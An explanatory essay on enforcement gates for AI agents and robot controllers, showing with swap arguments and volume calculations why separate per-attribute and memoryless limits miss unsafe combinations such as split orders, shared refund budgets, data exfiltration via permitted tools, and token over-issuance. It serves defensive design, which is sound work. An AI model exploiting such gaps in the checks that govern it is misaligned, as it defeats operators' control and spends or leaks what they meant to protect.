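# Why limits on each part of an agent's action miss unsafe combinations

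## What a gate that checks each attribute separately can and cannot express

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are functions that fetch information (e.g. read an email) or change something (e.g. make a bank transfer). *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. A surrounding program gives the model the user's task and the history so far, the model proposes a tool call, the program executes it, and the cycle repeats until the model decides the task is complete. The same agent may take a different route through the same task on another run, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out, so a single inspection isn't enough to approve its behaviour permanently.

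Developers therefore use a gate, a mechanism outside the agent that allows, blocks or alters each proposed action before it takes effect. An older term for this in computer security is "reference monitor". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a gate. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that an attacker can defeat instructions in the model's prompt by planting text in something the agent reads. Since the model's plan is untrusted, the model cannot also be the enforcer.

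For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company might have a tool, `place_order`, that requires a quantity and a unit price. Each call to that tool is an action with three attributes: the tool name, the quantity and the price. Management wants no order above $5,000. The gate has separate fields for quantity and price, so the administrator sets a limit that looks sensible for each. The quantity limit is 100 units because the company buys gloves by the hundred, and the price limit is $500 per unit because it buys $500 monitors.

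These are separate limits. Each checks only one attribute, and an action must pass all of them to go through. They also allow the agent to buy 100 monitors at $500 each, for $50,000, ten times the intended ceiling.

Separate limits accept every combination of individually permitted values, which is called a box or product set. For the purchasing gate, the box is a rectangle with quantities up to 100 along one side and prices up to $500 along the other. The safe set, meaning the actions that are acceptable, contains the orders for which quantity × price ≤ $5,000, so its edge is a curve. That inequality is a joint constraint, a condition on several attributes (or several actions) at once.

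### The swap argument

No numbers the administrator chose would have worked. An action with two attributes can be written as a pair (x, y). The gate has one test for x and another for y, and it accepts the pair when both tests pass. If it accepts (a, b) and (c, d), then a and c pass the first test and b and d pass the second, so it must also accept (a, d) and (c, b), even if one of those combinations is unsafe.

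1. Since the gate accepts (a, b), the value a passes the test for x and b passes the test for y.
2. Since the gate accepts (c, d), the value c passes the test for x and d passes the test for y.
3. So a and d both pass, and the gate accepts (a, d).
4. So c and b both pass, and the gate accepts (c, b).

If either (a, d) or (c, b) is unsafe, no set of separate limits can allow both original actions and block the unsafe one. In the purchasing case, the company wants to allow both original actions, which are buying 100 pairs of expensive gloves at $50 a pair and buying 10 monitors at $500 each. Each purchase totals $5,000.

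| | Unit price $50 | Unit price $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Quantity 100 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

Any gate with separate limits that accepts the two $5,000 orders must accept the $50,000 order as well.

The converse is also true. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) state that a set of pairs is a product set if and only if it is closed under "mix and match", which is the swap above. To see why closure is enough, let A be all the x-values that occur in the set and B all the y-values. Pick any a from A and any d from B. Since a occurs in some pair (a, b) and d occurs in some pair (c, d), by closure (a, d) is in the set too. The set therefore contains every combination of A with B. A rule writer can thus test whether separate limits are enough by looking for two safe actions whose swap is unsafe. If such a pair exists,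 separate limits must fail somewhere. If not, the safe set is a box, and separate limits can match it exactly. The test is the same with more than two attributes, except that a swap may exchange any selection of them.

The proof does not require the attributes to be numbers or to have an order. The tests could be lists of approved suppliers, patterns for file names, or a rule that quantities come in dozens. Roughgarden warns his students not to picture a box as a contiguous block, because the permitted values may be scattered. A gate with more sophisticated rules on a single attribute therefore still permits only a box, and adding more such rules does not change this. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, the classic theory of mechanisms that watch a program step by step, notes that several monitors running together enforce the conjunction of their individual policies. He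 considers this an advantage because designers can break a complex policy into parts. If every part concerns a single attribute, however, the conjunction is an overlap of boxes, which is itself a box.

In practice, gates usually set different argument limits for different tools, so the limits on a call's arguments depend on the tool it uses. The accepted set is then one box per tool, and the swap argument applies within each box.

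The swap test also works on published rules. One rule in an AWS article permits a bulk discount when the customer is in the platinum tier, the order is for at least 50 units, and the products are neither limited-edition nor seasonal. Each condition concerns one attribute, so the accepted requests form a box. Another rule in the article blocks limited-edition products only when the quantity exceeds 200. It accepts an order for 73 limited-edition units and one for 300 ordinary units, but swapping their quantities gives an order for 300 limited-edition units, which it blocks. This rule is therefore a joint constraint, and Cedar, the open-source language of both rules, can express some conditions that no box can. According to the proposal for the change (Cedar, 2024), policy writers could multiply an attribute only by a constant until a release in March 2024, so they could not set a ceiling on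 quantity × price before then.

### The same argument over time

Suppose the administrator now has a gate that calculates each order's total and blocks any order above $5,000. The agent can still place ten orders of $5,000 each.

A memoryless gate, which vendors call stateless, decides whether to accept an action by looking at that action alone. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar policies work this way by design, so the same request gets the same answer whatever came before. Let S be the set of single actions that the gate accepts. A sequence of n actions gets through exactly when every action in it belongs to S, so the set of accepted sequences is S × S × … × S, with n factors. This set is again a box, with the whole sequence in place of the action and each step in place of an attribute.

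So the swap applies to steps. Say that $5,000 is also the most the company wants to spend in a week. It is safe to spend it all on either Monday or Tuesday and only check stock on the other day. A memoryless gate that accepts both of these weeks must also accept a week with a $5,000 order on each day, which exceeds the weekly limit. Giving the gate a clock and a different limit for each weekday changes the factors, but the set of weeks it accepts is still a product.

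A gate that applies the same test at every step also cannot enforce an order of events, a limit that does not arise in the two-attribute case. Schneider's standard example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A message sent after the read might leak the file's contents, while one sent before it cannot. Both sequences consist of the same two actions, so a gate with no memory accepts both or neither. One bit of memory is enough to enforce this rule. Schneider draws a machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read", which moves from the first to the second when a file is first read and rejects every send from then on.

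Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, the path of steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would be a violation. Ordinary access control, in which each agent has a list of permitted tools, is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. An agent with permission to query a database and send email can send data out of the company. Adjusting either permission cannot separate that use from ordinary ones, because the check does not take the agent's earlier steps or the arguments of the call as inputs.

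For some tasks, the correct limit also does not yet exist when somebody writes the policy. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to refund the person who sent the user money last week. The tightest list of tools that permits this job contains one for listing transactions and one for sending money, which lets the agent send any sum to any account. Fixed limits on the amount and recipient do not solve this problem, because the agent learns the right amount and recipient only by reading the transaction history. A rule for this case has to refer to the result of an earlier step.

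In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) sent 500 individually valid requests to two gates that used the same scoring. The stateless gate approved all 500, while the gate with memory let 2 through on its own. This result is almost true by definition, since the workload contained nothing that a stateless gate could have rejected. An experiment in *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compares ways of enforcing security rules on tool calls, is more informative. Removing the rules that connect data sources to their destinations left verdicts on single calls correct, but caused failures on cases where the system should have blocked a combination. Tiffany and colleagues assumed an attacker in full control of the agent and checked whether each policy left any route to the attack open. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, their history-dependent policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks, about twice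 the rate of plain tool lists. Some of that gain presumably comes from conditions on arguments, which plain tool lists lack, rather than from memory.

### Two ways to be wrong, and why designers accept them

A gate can admit an unsafe action or block a safe one. Limits of 100 units and $500 per unit admit unsafe orders. Lowering the price limit to $50 prevents this, since the largest possible order is then 100 × $50 = $5,000, but it also blocks the purchase of a single $500 monitor. By the swap argument, every other pair of limits also makes at least one of these mistakes. Measured by volume, even the smallest achievable mistakes are surprisingly large when there are many attributes. A memoryless gate in Schneider's example must likewise either permit both reading and sending, which allows the leak, or forbid one of them outright.

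Counting violations alone is therefore a poor way to judge a gate. Schneider observes that any stricter policy also enforces the original one, and that the strictest policy permits no execution at all. Kaptein and colleagues account for this in their objective, which maximises the value of completed tasks subject to a budget for expected violations. Blocking every task would reduce both violations and value to zero.

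Separate limits and memoryless gates have real advantages despite this defect, and Cedar's designers have described those that come from doing without memory. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* (2023) reports typical decision times under one millisecond with hundreds of policies in force. Cedar has no loops, which bounds the time a decision can take, and its policies cannot change any stored state, so a server can evaluate them in parallel and a reader can consider them in any order. AWS adds that an auditor without technical training can read the bulk-discount rule, and that software can prove facts about a whole set of such rules, for example that an edit has made it more permissive. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a general tension in which a policy language becomes harder to keep fast, safe and open to analysis as it becomes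 able to express more.

Those arguments support ignoring past requests more than they support checking attributes separately, since Cedar permits joint conditions within one request. The closest evidence on separate checks comes from program analysis, where tools compute bounds on a program's variables without running it. Antoine Miné's *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* describes methods that bound each variable by itself as fast but imprecise, because they cannot encode relations between variables. It describes methods that track those relations as much more precise but very computationally demanding. A gate needs less computation because it evaluates one concrete action at a time, and multiplying a quantity by a price takes almost none. The added effort of a joint rule is mostly human. Purchasing can own the quantity limit and finance the price limit, and either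 can change its number without consulting the other, but somebody has to know that the product matters before anyone can write the joint rule. In *ToolGuardian*, the more important burden of enforcement was likewise the work of designing the rule vocabulary, encoding the policies, defining exceptions for legitimate behaviour and validating the decisions.

A gate that decides by history also needs a log with trustworthy timestamps and durable storage, and its operator must keep each customer's history separate, as InfoQ reports of AWS's own extension to Cedar. Decisions can slow down as the log grows, and Cedar's formal analysis tools don't cover rules that refer to the past. A memoryless gate needs no log, so an operator can run copies of it on a hundred servers, and they will make the same decisions without exchanging data as long as they hold the same rules.

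## How much a box must wrongly allow or wrongly block

In Wang's *Matoi* (2026), a support agent refunds a customer $73. The current policy allows at most $80 per refund, and a shared ledger separately limits the total of all refunds. If the ledger allowed $100 in total, two $73 refunds would each be within the $80 limit but together exceed the total limit by $46.

Separate limits cannot match a shared budget, by the swap argument, and we can calculate how large their mistakes must be. Let x₁, …, xₙ ≥ 0 be the amounts, such as n refunds in one batch or over a day, and let B be the budget. The safe set contains every combination with x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B.

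### The outer box and the inner box

The outer box is the smallest box that contains the whole safe set. Any one refund may use the entire budget B if the others are zero, so every ceiling has to be B, and the box has volume Bⁿ. The safe set fills 1/n! of that volume.

1. Replace the amounts with their running totals: s₁ = x₁, s₂ = x₁ + x₂, and so on up to sₙ. This shears the safe set, like pushing a deck of cards sideways, and leaves its volume unchanged.
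2. The amounts are non-negative and within budget exactly when 0 ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ ≤ B.
3. A list of n numbers between 0 and B can come in n! orders. By symmetry each order takes up the same share of the box, and increasing order is one of them.

The safe set therefore has volume Bⁿ/n!, so the unsafe share of the outer box is half for two amounts, five-sixths for three and 119/120 for five.

*AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another, shows an outer box in practice. Its tokens carry a spending ceiling, for example 50 cents. The component that verifies a token does not add up what agents have already spent, because the protocol leaves that to the surrounding system. If that system doesn't track totals either, an agent with 50 cents to spend could issue ten 50-cent tokens and authorise $5.

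An inner box lies inside the safe set, so it allows nothing unsafe. If its ceilings are c₁, …, cₙ, the largest total it allows is c₁ + … + cₙ, so the box is safe exactly when c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ B. Its volume is the product of the ceilings, which for a fixed sum is largest when the ceilings are equal. The largest inner box therefore has a ceiling of B/n on each amount and a volume of (B/n)ⁿ. The safe set has a volume of Bⁿ/n!, so this box covers a fraction n!/nⁿ of it.

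| Number of amounts | Unsafe share of the outer box | Share of the safe set inside the largest inner box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 3.84% |
| 10 | 99.99997% | 0.036% |

Few other safe sets have such a simple formula. *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets* (Behroozi, 2019) treats finding the largest box inside a general convex set as an optimisation problem and gives an algorithm for it.

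The inner box can also cover a much smaller share of the safe set than it does for a budget. *Finding all Maximal Area Parallelograms in a Convex Polygon* (2017) cites a theorem that every convex region of the plane contains a parallelogram with at least half its area. A similar theorem in three dimensions has the ratio 3!/3³, which is the 22.2% in the table. But those shapes may be tilted, while separate limits always give a box aligned with the axes. Suppose a refund must match the original charge to within $1, and both are at most $100. The safe set is a thin diagonal strip with an area of 199. The largest box inside it has an area of 1, about 0.5% of the strip.

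### Volumes are not probabilities

These percentages weight every combination in the box equally, but real agents do not spread their actions evenly. If none of five refunds exceeds 20% of the budget, their total is always safe, even under a gate whose outer box is 99.2% unsafe. If the five refunds are independent and each is equally likely to be any amount from zero to 40% of the budget, their total exceeds the budget half the time.

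Counting states can also make an agent look safer than it is. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, construct an agent that passes through an enormous number of states and makes a dangerous request in exactly one. Almost all of its states are safe, yet it is certain to make the request if it runs for long enough. They consider weighting inputs by how likely users are to send them, but point out that this measure is useless against a malicious actor, who would pick the dangerous input on purpose.

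For such an attacker, the worst corner of the box matters more than its volume. The outer box allows every amount to be B at once, so the attacker can spend n times the budget. With five amounts, that is five times the budget, which is bad but less dramatic than 99.2%.

Actions may also gather near a limit without any attacker. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of robot learning, describes gates that replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. These replacements all lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the robot tries boundary actions disproportionately often. The volumes are best read as a measure of how quickly the problem grows with the number of attributes. Estimating how often a gate will fail requires data on what the agent actually does.

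### Shrinking the box

Lowering the ceiling on each refund blocks more unsafe combinations, but also more safe ones. When two refunds share a $100 budget, a $100 ceiling on each blocks no safe combinations, but both ceilings have to drop to $50 to rule out every unsafe one. With ceilings of $75, 22% of the area the gate accepts is unsafe, and the gate blocks 12.5% of the safe area.

The ceilings don't have to be equal, and an operator who can choose them late will waste less. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library in which an agent that delegates work to a second agent also gives it part of its budget. The library subtracts that allowance from the first agent's budget, so the two cannot spend the same money twice. Each split is an inner box, and the first agent can fit its sides to the task. It still has to guess the allowance, because too much leaves the first agent short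 and too little stops the second.

The amounts in this example must not be negative. An early version of the library accepted negative allowances, so the first agent's budget grew when it handed one over. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version.

### Using many boxes

A gate can instead store a list of boxes and accept an action if any box contains it. For two refunds sharing $100, the boxes might have ceilings of $10 and $90, $20 and $80, and so on up to $90 and $10. Those nine boxes form a staircase under the budget line and cover 90% of the safe set.

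The same construction works for any number of amounts.

1. Divide B into k equal steps. Each box gives every amount a ceiling of at least one step, and the n ceilings add up to k steps.
2. To count the boxes, lay the k steps in a row and cut the row into n pieces. There are k − 1 gaps, and n − 1 of them get a cut, so the number of boxes is C(k−1, n−1), the number of ways to choose n − 1 things from k − 1.
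3. The steps also divide the space into small cells with sides of B/k. The boxes together cover every cell whose upper corner is within the budget. Each such cell corresponds to n different running totals chosen from the numbers 1 to k, so there are C(k, n) cells.
4. Each cell has volume (B/k)ⁿ. Dividing the total by the safe volume Bⁿ/n! gives a coverage of k(k−1)…(k−n+1)/kⁿ.

To cover at least 90%, one looks for the smallest k that makes this fraction 0.9 or more.

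| Number of amounts | Steps needed | Coverage | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10·9/10² = 90% | C(9, 1) = 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 30·29·28/30³ = 90.2% | C(29, 2) = 406 |
| 5 | 97 | 97·96·95·94·93/97⁵ = 90.1% | C(96, 4) = 3,321,960 |

Each row gives the smallest number of steps that reaches 90% coverage. With one step fewer, coverage is 89.9% for three amounts (k = 29) and 89.96% for five (k = 96). Covering 95% for five amounts takes 197 steps and about 60 million boxes. For two amounts, no other arrangement of nine boxes covers more than the grid, but for three or more, an uneven arrangement might need fewer boxes.

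Engineers meet the same trade-off for other shapes. In *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003) look for one collection of boxes that fits inside a flat-sided region and another that covers it. They want to minimise both the volume error and the number of boxes, but these aims conflict. They suggest that the method could be extended to other building blocks, such as octagons.

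With a list of boxes, departments can also no longer set their ceilings independently, because the permitted value of one amount depends on which box the others fit into. The gate can replace the list of 3.3 million boxes with a single addition. An action fits into one of the boxes exactly when the amounts, each rounded up to a whole number of steps (and at least one), add up to no more than k steps.

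### Limiting the sum

The remaining fix is to have the gate add the amounts and limit their sum. The sum is a derived attribute, which is a quantity the gate computes from several attributes or from the history. The limit "sum ≤ B" accepts the whole safe set and nothing else, for any number of amounts.

Whether a limit works therefore depends on which quantities it applies to, since $100 fails as a limit on each refund but works as a limit on their total. The purchasing rule from the previous section has the same structure. For positive numbers, the logarithm of quantity × price is the sum of the two logarithms, so a ceiling on the product limits that sum.

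Someone still has to find the right quantity to limit, and program analysis has a standard catalogue of candidates. *Non-Numerical Weakly Relational Domains* (2024) describes methods that fix a finite set of weighted sums in advance, called templates, and track limits only on those. The best-known choice is the octagon, which limits each variable by itself and also the sum and difference of every two variables. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* places it between boxes and general linear constraints in both computation required and expressive power. An octagon describes the strip of matching refunds and charges exactly, because that rule limits a difference.

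For a budget B shared by three or more amounts, however, limits on pairs still allow unsafe combinations. The tightest pair limits that block nothing safe are xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ B for every pair. Three refunds of B/2 satisfy all of these limits but total 1.5B. The combinations that the pair limits accept fall into two groups. Those in which no amount exceeds B/2 fill a volume of (B/2)ⁿ. In the rest, exactly one amount exceeds B/2 and each of the others is at most B minus that amount, which adds another (B/2)ⁿ. Safe combinations fill only Bⁿ/n!, so for three amounts, a third of what the pair limits accept is unsafe, down from 83.3% with separate limits. For five amounts, the unsafe share is 86.7%, down from 99.2%.

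Program analysts accept this imprecision because greater precision takes more computing time. According to *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables for octagons, and exponentially for general linear constraints. Even with octagons, the analyser's developers had to divide their variables into small groups. A gate that only adds up refunds avoids this extra computing time.

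When nobody knows which quantity to limit, it may be possible to find one from data. Krasowski and colleagues warn that describing a robot's safe actions by a box can make the robot too cautious. They propose collecting the safe sets from many situations and applying principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sums along which data vary most. Limits on those sums might fit the safe sets better than limits on the original attributes. They did not test this idea in their experiments.

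*Bounded Agents* (2026) derives its attributes from the history of a chain of agents that delegate work to one another. The infrastructure tracks six ceilings that the agents cannot negotiate, including ones on cumulative damage, irreversible effects and computing cost. These ceilings stop the repeated small actions that a limit on each action lets through. But six separate ceilings still form a box, now in six derived attributes. If a moderate number of irreversible effects were acceptable on ordinary data but not on the most sensitive data, separate ceilings on the number of effects and on sensitivity could not make the limit on effects depend on how sensitive the data is.

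Some safe sets can't be described by a limit on a weighted sum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) allows for obstacles, which are forbidden regions surrounded by permitted ones. A ceiling on a weighted sum can't exclude an obstacle without also excluding some of the permitted region around it, but a minimum distance from the obstacle can. In principle, a single limit can match any safe set exactly if it applies to a derived attribute that records whether the action is safe. In practice, that attribute can be hard to compute from the information available to the gate. If the refunds arrive one at a time, for example, even computing their sum requires a record of the earlier ones.

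### Three capabilities that are safe in pairs

Now suppose the attributes are three capabilities, P, Q and R, rather than amounts. Each attribute is 1 if the agent has that capability and 0 if it does not. An agent can safely have any two of the capabilities but not all three, so of the eight combinations, only (1, 1, 1) is unsafe.

Each capability is present in some safe combination and absent from another, so a gate with separate limits that blocks nothing safe must allow both values of all three attributes. The outer box therefore contains every combination, including the unsafe (1, 1, 1), and the gate blocks nothing. The largest inner box bans one capability. It allows four of the seven safe combinations and blocks the other three.

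A gate that checks pairs of capabilities does no better. Any two of P, Q and R are safe together, so the gate has to permit every pair, and it therefore also permits an agent with the dangerous combination of all three. Likewise, if ten capabilities are dangerous only when all ten are present, a gate that checks every group of nine will still pass an agent that has all ten.

A limit on the number of capabilities, "at most two", is exact. A list of three boxes, each banning a different capability, is also exact, but the list grows quickly with more capabilities. A rule of "at most 10 out of 20" needs 184,756 boxes, one for each way of choosing the ten capabilities the agent may have.

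Counting works here because the three capabilities are interchangeable. For cases where they aren't, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the safe combinations by listing the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any one member is removed. P, Q and R together form such a set. In Spera's model, removing capabilities from a safe agent never makes it unsafe, so a combination is safe exactly when it contains no minimal unsafe set. A gate can prepare the list in advance and check whether each new combination contains a set on it.

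Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. That appears to be a mistake. Spera's own algorithm quickly computes everything that a set of capabilities makes possible. Running it once on the whole set and once with each member removed settles the question, so a set of n capabilities needs only n + 1 runs. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard because there can be so many of them. If a forbidden result requires one capability from each of twenty different pairs, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, just over a million.

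### Testing whether separate limits are enough

When each amount draws on its own budget, the safe set is a box and separate limits are exact. The same is true when something else already keeps the amounts within a shared budget. For example, if five customers each spent at most $20 and a refund cannot exceed the purchase, their refunds cannot total more than $100, so a shared $100 budget would not rule out any combination of them.

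Few operators have a formula for their safe set, but they usually have examples of safe actions. They can run the swap test on those examples as follows.

1. Collect actions that are known to be safe, including some that take each attribute to its most extreme safe value.
2. Choose two of them, and replace one attribute's value in the first with the value from the second.
3. Find out whether the new action is safe, by asking someone who understands the risk or by running a simulation.
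4. If it is unsafe, separate limits are not enough. If it is safe, add it to the collection and continue.

Checking changes to one attribute at a time is enough. Starting with one safe action and replacing its values one by one can produce any combination of values from the collection, so if every replacement gives a safe action, the final combination is safe. For the three capabilities, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both safe, and copying the last value from the second to the first gives (1, 1, 1).

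The test also shows which attributes need a joint constraint. If replacing the recipient of a refund never makes a safe action unsafe, a separate list of permitted recipients is enough, and only the amounts need a joint constraint.

The choice of examples affects how quickly the test finds a problem. If pairs of refunds are spread evenly over the safe set of a two-refund budget, a random replacement breaks the budget one time in six, so twenty independent tries would reveal the problem with a probability of about 97%. But if a log of ordinary business contains no refund above $50, no replacement can take the total of two refunds past $100. The extreme examples therefore matter, because refunds of ($100, $0) and ($0, $100) are both safe, but one replacement gives ($100, $100).

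## Robot controllers: a torque limit on each joint and a power limit on the whole machine

A robot's power supply also calls for a limit on a weighted sum, except that the weights change as the robot moves. Take an arm with two motorised joints. The controller's action has two attributes, the torque (turning force) on each joint, and each motor can take up to 10 newton-metres (N·m). Both motors share a 40-watt supply. Ignoring losses, a motor draws its torque times its joint's speed in radians per second (rad/s). When the joints turn at 4 and 2 rad/s, a torque pair (a, b) is therefore safe only if

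4a + 2b ≤ 40.

Full torque on both joints needs 4 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 60 W. Each motor is within its own limit, but together they need 50% more power than the supply's limit.

If we count only torques that push each joint the way it is already turning, the two torque limits allow a square of torque combinations with an area of 100, and the power limit cuts a triangle with an area of 25 off its corner. The largest box that fits inside the remaining safe set allows 5 N·m on the faster first joint and 10 N·m on the slower second joint. This box covers two-thirds of the safe set, and it holds the fast joint to half its torque limit even when the slow joint is idle.

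Those ceilings suit only one pair of speeds.

| Joint speeds (rad/s) | Power at full torque | Largest inner box (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 40 W | 10 by 10 |
| 4 and 2 | 60 W | 5 by 10 |
| 2 and 4 | 60 W | 10 by 5 |
| 10 and 10 | 200 W | 2 by 2 |

If the speeds change from (4, 2) to (2, 4), the 5-by-10 box allows 2 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 50 W, which is above the 40 W limit. A fixed box has to be safe at the fastest motion the arm can make. If both joints can reach 10 rad/s, each must be limited to 2 N·m, and the arm could then use at most 12 W at 4 and 2 rad/s. A gate can keep the box inside the safe set by recomputing the torque limits from the measured speeds many times a second, but at 4 and 2 rad/s the box still excludes a third of the safe torque combinations. The original torque limits are enough by themselves only when the two speeds add up to 4 rad/s or less.

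### Learning with a limit on every action

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward for the results, and adjusting it to earn more reward. In action-constrained reinforcement learning, every action must also satisfy known conditions, starting with the first training step, because an untrained policy can damage a real robot.

The standard algorithms already limit each joint's torque separately. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes how the last step of the policy network passes each torque through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by that joint's limit. Because this step handles each torque separately, it cannot enforce a power limit, which caps a weighted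 sum of the torques. That requires a further step that takes all the torques as input.

### Correcting an unsafe pair of torques

Projection replaces an unsafe action, such as the proposal (10, 10) at speeds of 4 and 2 rad/s, with the nearest safe one.

1. The proposal needs 60 W, which is 20 W too much.
2. The shortest way to reduce power is to move against the vector of speeds, (4, 2). Subtracting that vector once saves 4² + 2² = 20 W.
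3. The corrected action is (10, 10) − (4, 2) = (6, 8), which needs 24 + 16 = 40 W.

The fast joint loses more torque because each newton-metre there uses more power. Satisfying one limit can break another, so the gate has to solve for all of them at once, minimising the squared distance to the proposed action. When the limits are linear constraints, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem with fast solvers.

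A simpler method is to scale both torques by 40/60, which gives (6.67, 6.67). This is slightly further from the proposal than (6, 8), but it keeps the ratio of the torques and so the direction in which the arm pushes. The general version, α-projection, picks a centre inside the safe set and moves an unsafe action straight towards it until the action reaches the edge of the set. Here the centre can be zero torque, which lies inside the safe set because the motors can also brake.

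Other mappings change safe actions as well as unsafe ones. Kasaura and colleagues propose radial squashing, which applies tanh to a proposed action's distance from the centre so that every proposal lands inside the safe set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) studies a related method, the ray mask, which shrinks the whole range of possible actions onto the safe set. It also adds a hyperbolic version that changes safe actions less. The methods give these results for the arm, with zero torque as the centre.

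| Method | (10, 10), unsafe | (5, 5), safe | (10, 0), safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings of the inner box | (5, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Projection | (6, 8) | (5, 5) | (10, 0) |
| Scaling to the edge | (6.67, 6.67) | (5, 5) | (10, 0) |
| Radial squashing | (6.03, 6.03) | (4.23, 4.23) | (7.62, 0) |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | (6.67, 6.67) | (4.68, 4.68) | (10, 0) |

A policy trained with radial squashing can learn to compensate by commanding more torque than it needs. A finished controller hasn't learned to do this, so projection or scaling, which leave the safe command (5, 5) unchanged, are better for a gate added afterwards.

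A gate can also discard the proposed action and run a fallback, such as a tested stopping routine, which Krasowski and colleagues call replacement. In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and a small quadrotor drone, replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, object that the fallback may differ so much from the proposed action that the robot never finishes its task. Balancing favours replacement because a fallback that steadies the machine also performs the task.

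The newest approach trains a second network to generate safe actions. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) describes a way to do this without first collecting examples of safe actions.

1. They define a violation signal that is zero for a safe action and grows with the size of the breach. In the two-joint example it could be the number of watts above 40, so (10, 10) would score 20.
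2. The generator receives random numbers and the parts of the robot's state that affect the constraint, and turns them into an action. It is a normalising flow, a reversible network that makes it possible to calculate how much it stretches or compresses each region of its input.
3. Training minimises 1,000 times the violation minus the logarithm of the stretching. The first term pushes the outputs into the safe set, and the second stops them from bunching up in one part of it.
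4. The generator is then frozen, and the reinforcement learning policy chooses its input instead of choosing torques directly.
5. Projection corrects the few unsafe actions that the generator still produces.

### What projection does to learning

According to Walter and colleagues, the gate is useful during training even in a simulator, where nothing can break, because a policy trained without it may come to depend on unsafe actions and then perform badly once a gate blocks them. But projection removes information the policy could learn from. The proposals (8, 9) and (10, 10) need 50 W and 60 W, and projection sends both to (6, 8). Both then lead to the same motion and the same reward, so the policy has no way to learn that (8, 9) was the smaller mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

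It matters because these algorithms estimate how the reward would change if the action changed slightly, then follow that slope to improve the policy. If the first torque in the proposal (10, 10) rises by 1 N·m, the projected action changes by (0.2, −0.4), which slides it along the 40 W line. If the proposal moves along the vector (4, 2), the projected action does not change at all. Suppose the best action is (4, 7), which needs only 30 W and lies directly behind (6, 8) along that vector. To reach it, the policy has to move in the direction where the slope is zero. Scaling to the edge also gives zero slope along the line to its centre, while radial squashing and the ray mask keep some slope in every direction, though it can be shallow.

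Developers can make the correction part of the environment or the last layer of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the policy trains as if its proposals went straight to the robot, and the algorithm needs no changes. If it is the last layer of the policy, training also calculates how changes in the proposal affect the corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. The individual training updates are also identical for one family of algorithms, which choose actions at random and use a critic (a second network that predicts future reward) that scores only states.

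The two versions differ for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. In the environment version, the critic scores proposals. A perfect critic would give every proposal between (6, 8) and (10, 10) the same score, but a real critic's errors can leave enough slope to follow. In the policy version, the zero slope comes from the geometry of projection, so it is always there.

The usual remedy in the environment version is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared size of the correction. The squared size is 20 for (10, 10) and 5 for (8, 9), so the two proposals no longer receive the same reward. In the policy version, developers can add the same penalty to the training loss, but this moves the proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train an extra critic to predict future penalties, which can move the policy's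 proposals into the interior of the set.

### The 2023 benchmark

Kasaura and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods. They used four simulated robots: a two-joint arm (Reacher), a three-joint hopper, and the six-joint Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Every robot had a torque limit on each joint, and most tests added a constraint on the torques in combination.

- One type capped the sum of torque times speed over all joints, as in the two-joint example.
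- A second counted only the joints that draw power, so that a braking joint could not offset another.
- Others capped a sum of squared torques, in some cases with weights that depended on the joint angles.

The benchmark compared 13 algorithms, with ten runs of each. Nine were built on the learning method TD3 and four on another called SAC. The table gives average rewards for three of the tests, and higher rewards are better. The Walker2d test combines a power cap with an angle-dependent cap on squared torques.

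| Method | Arm, squared torques | HalfCheetah, power | Walker2d, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, critic trained only on corrected actions | −4.65 | 6,062 | 856 |
| TD3, correction in the environment | 17.81 | 8,255 | 3,959 |
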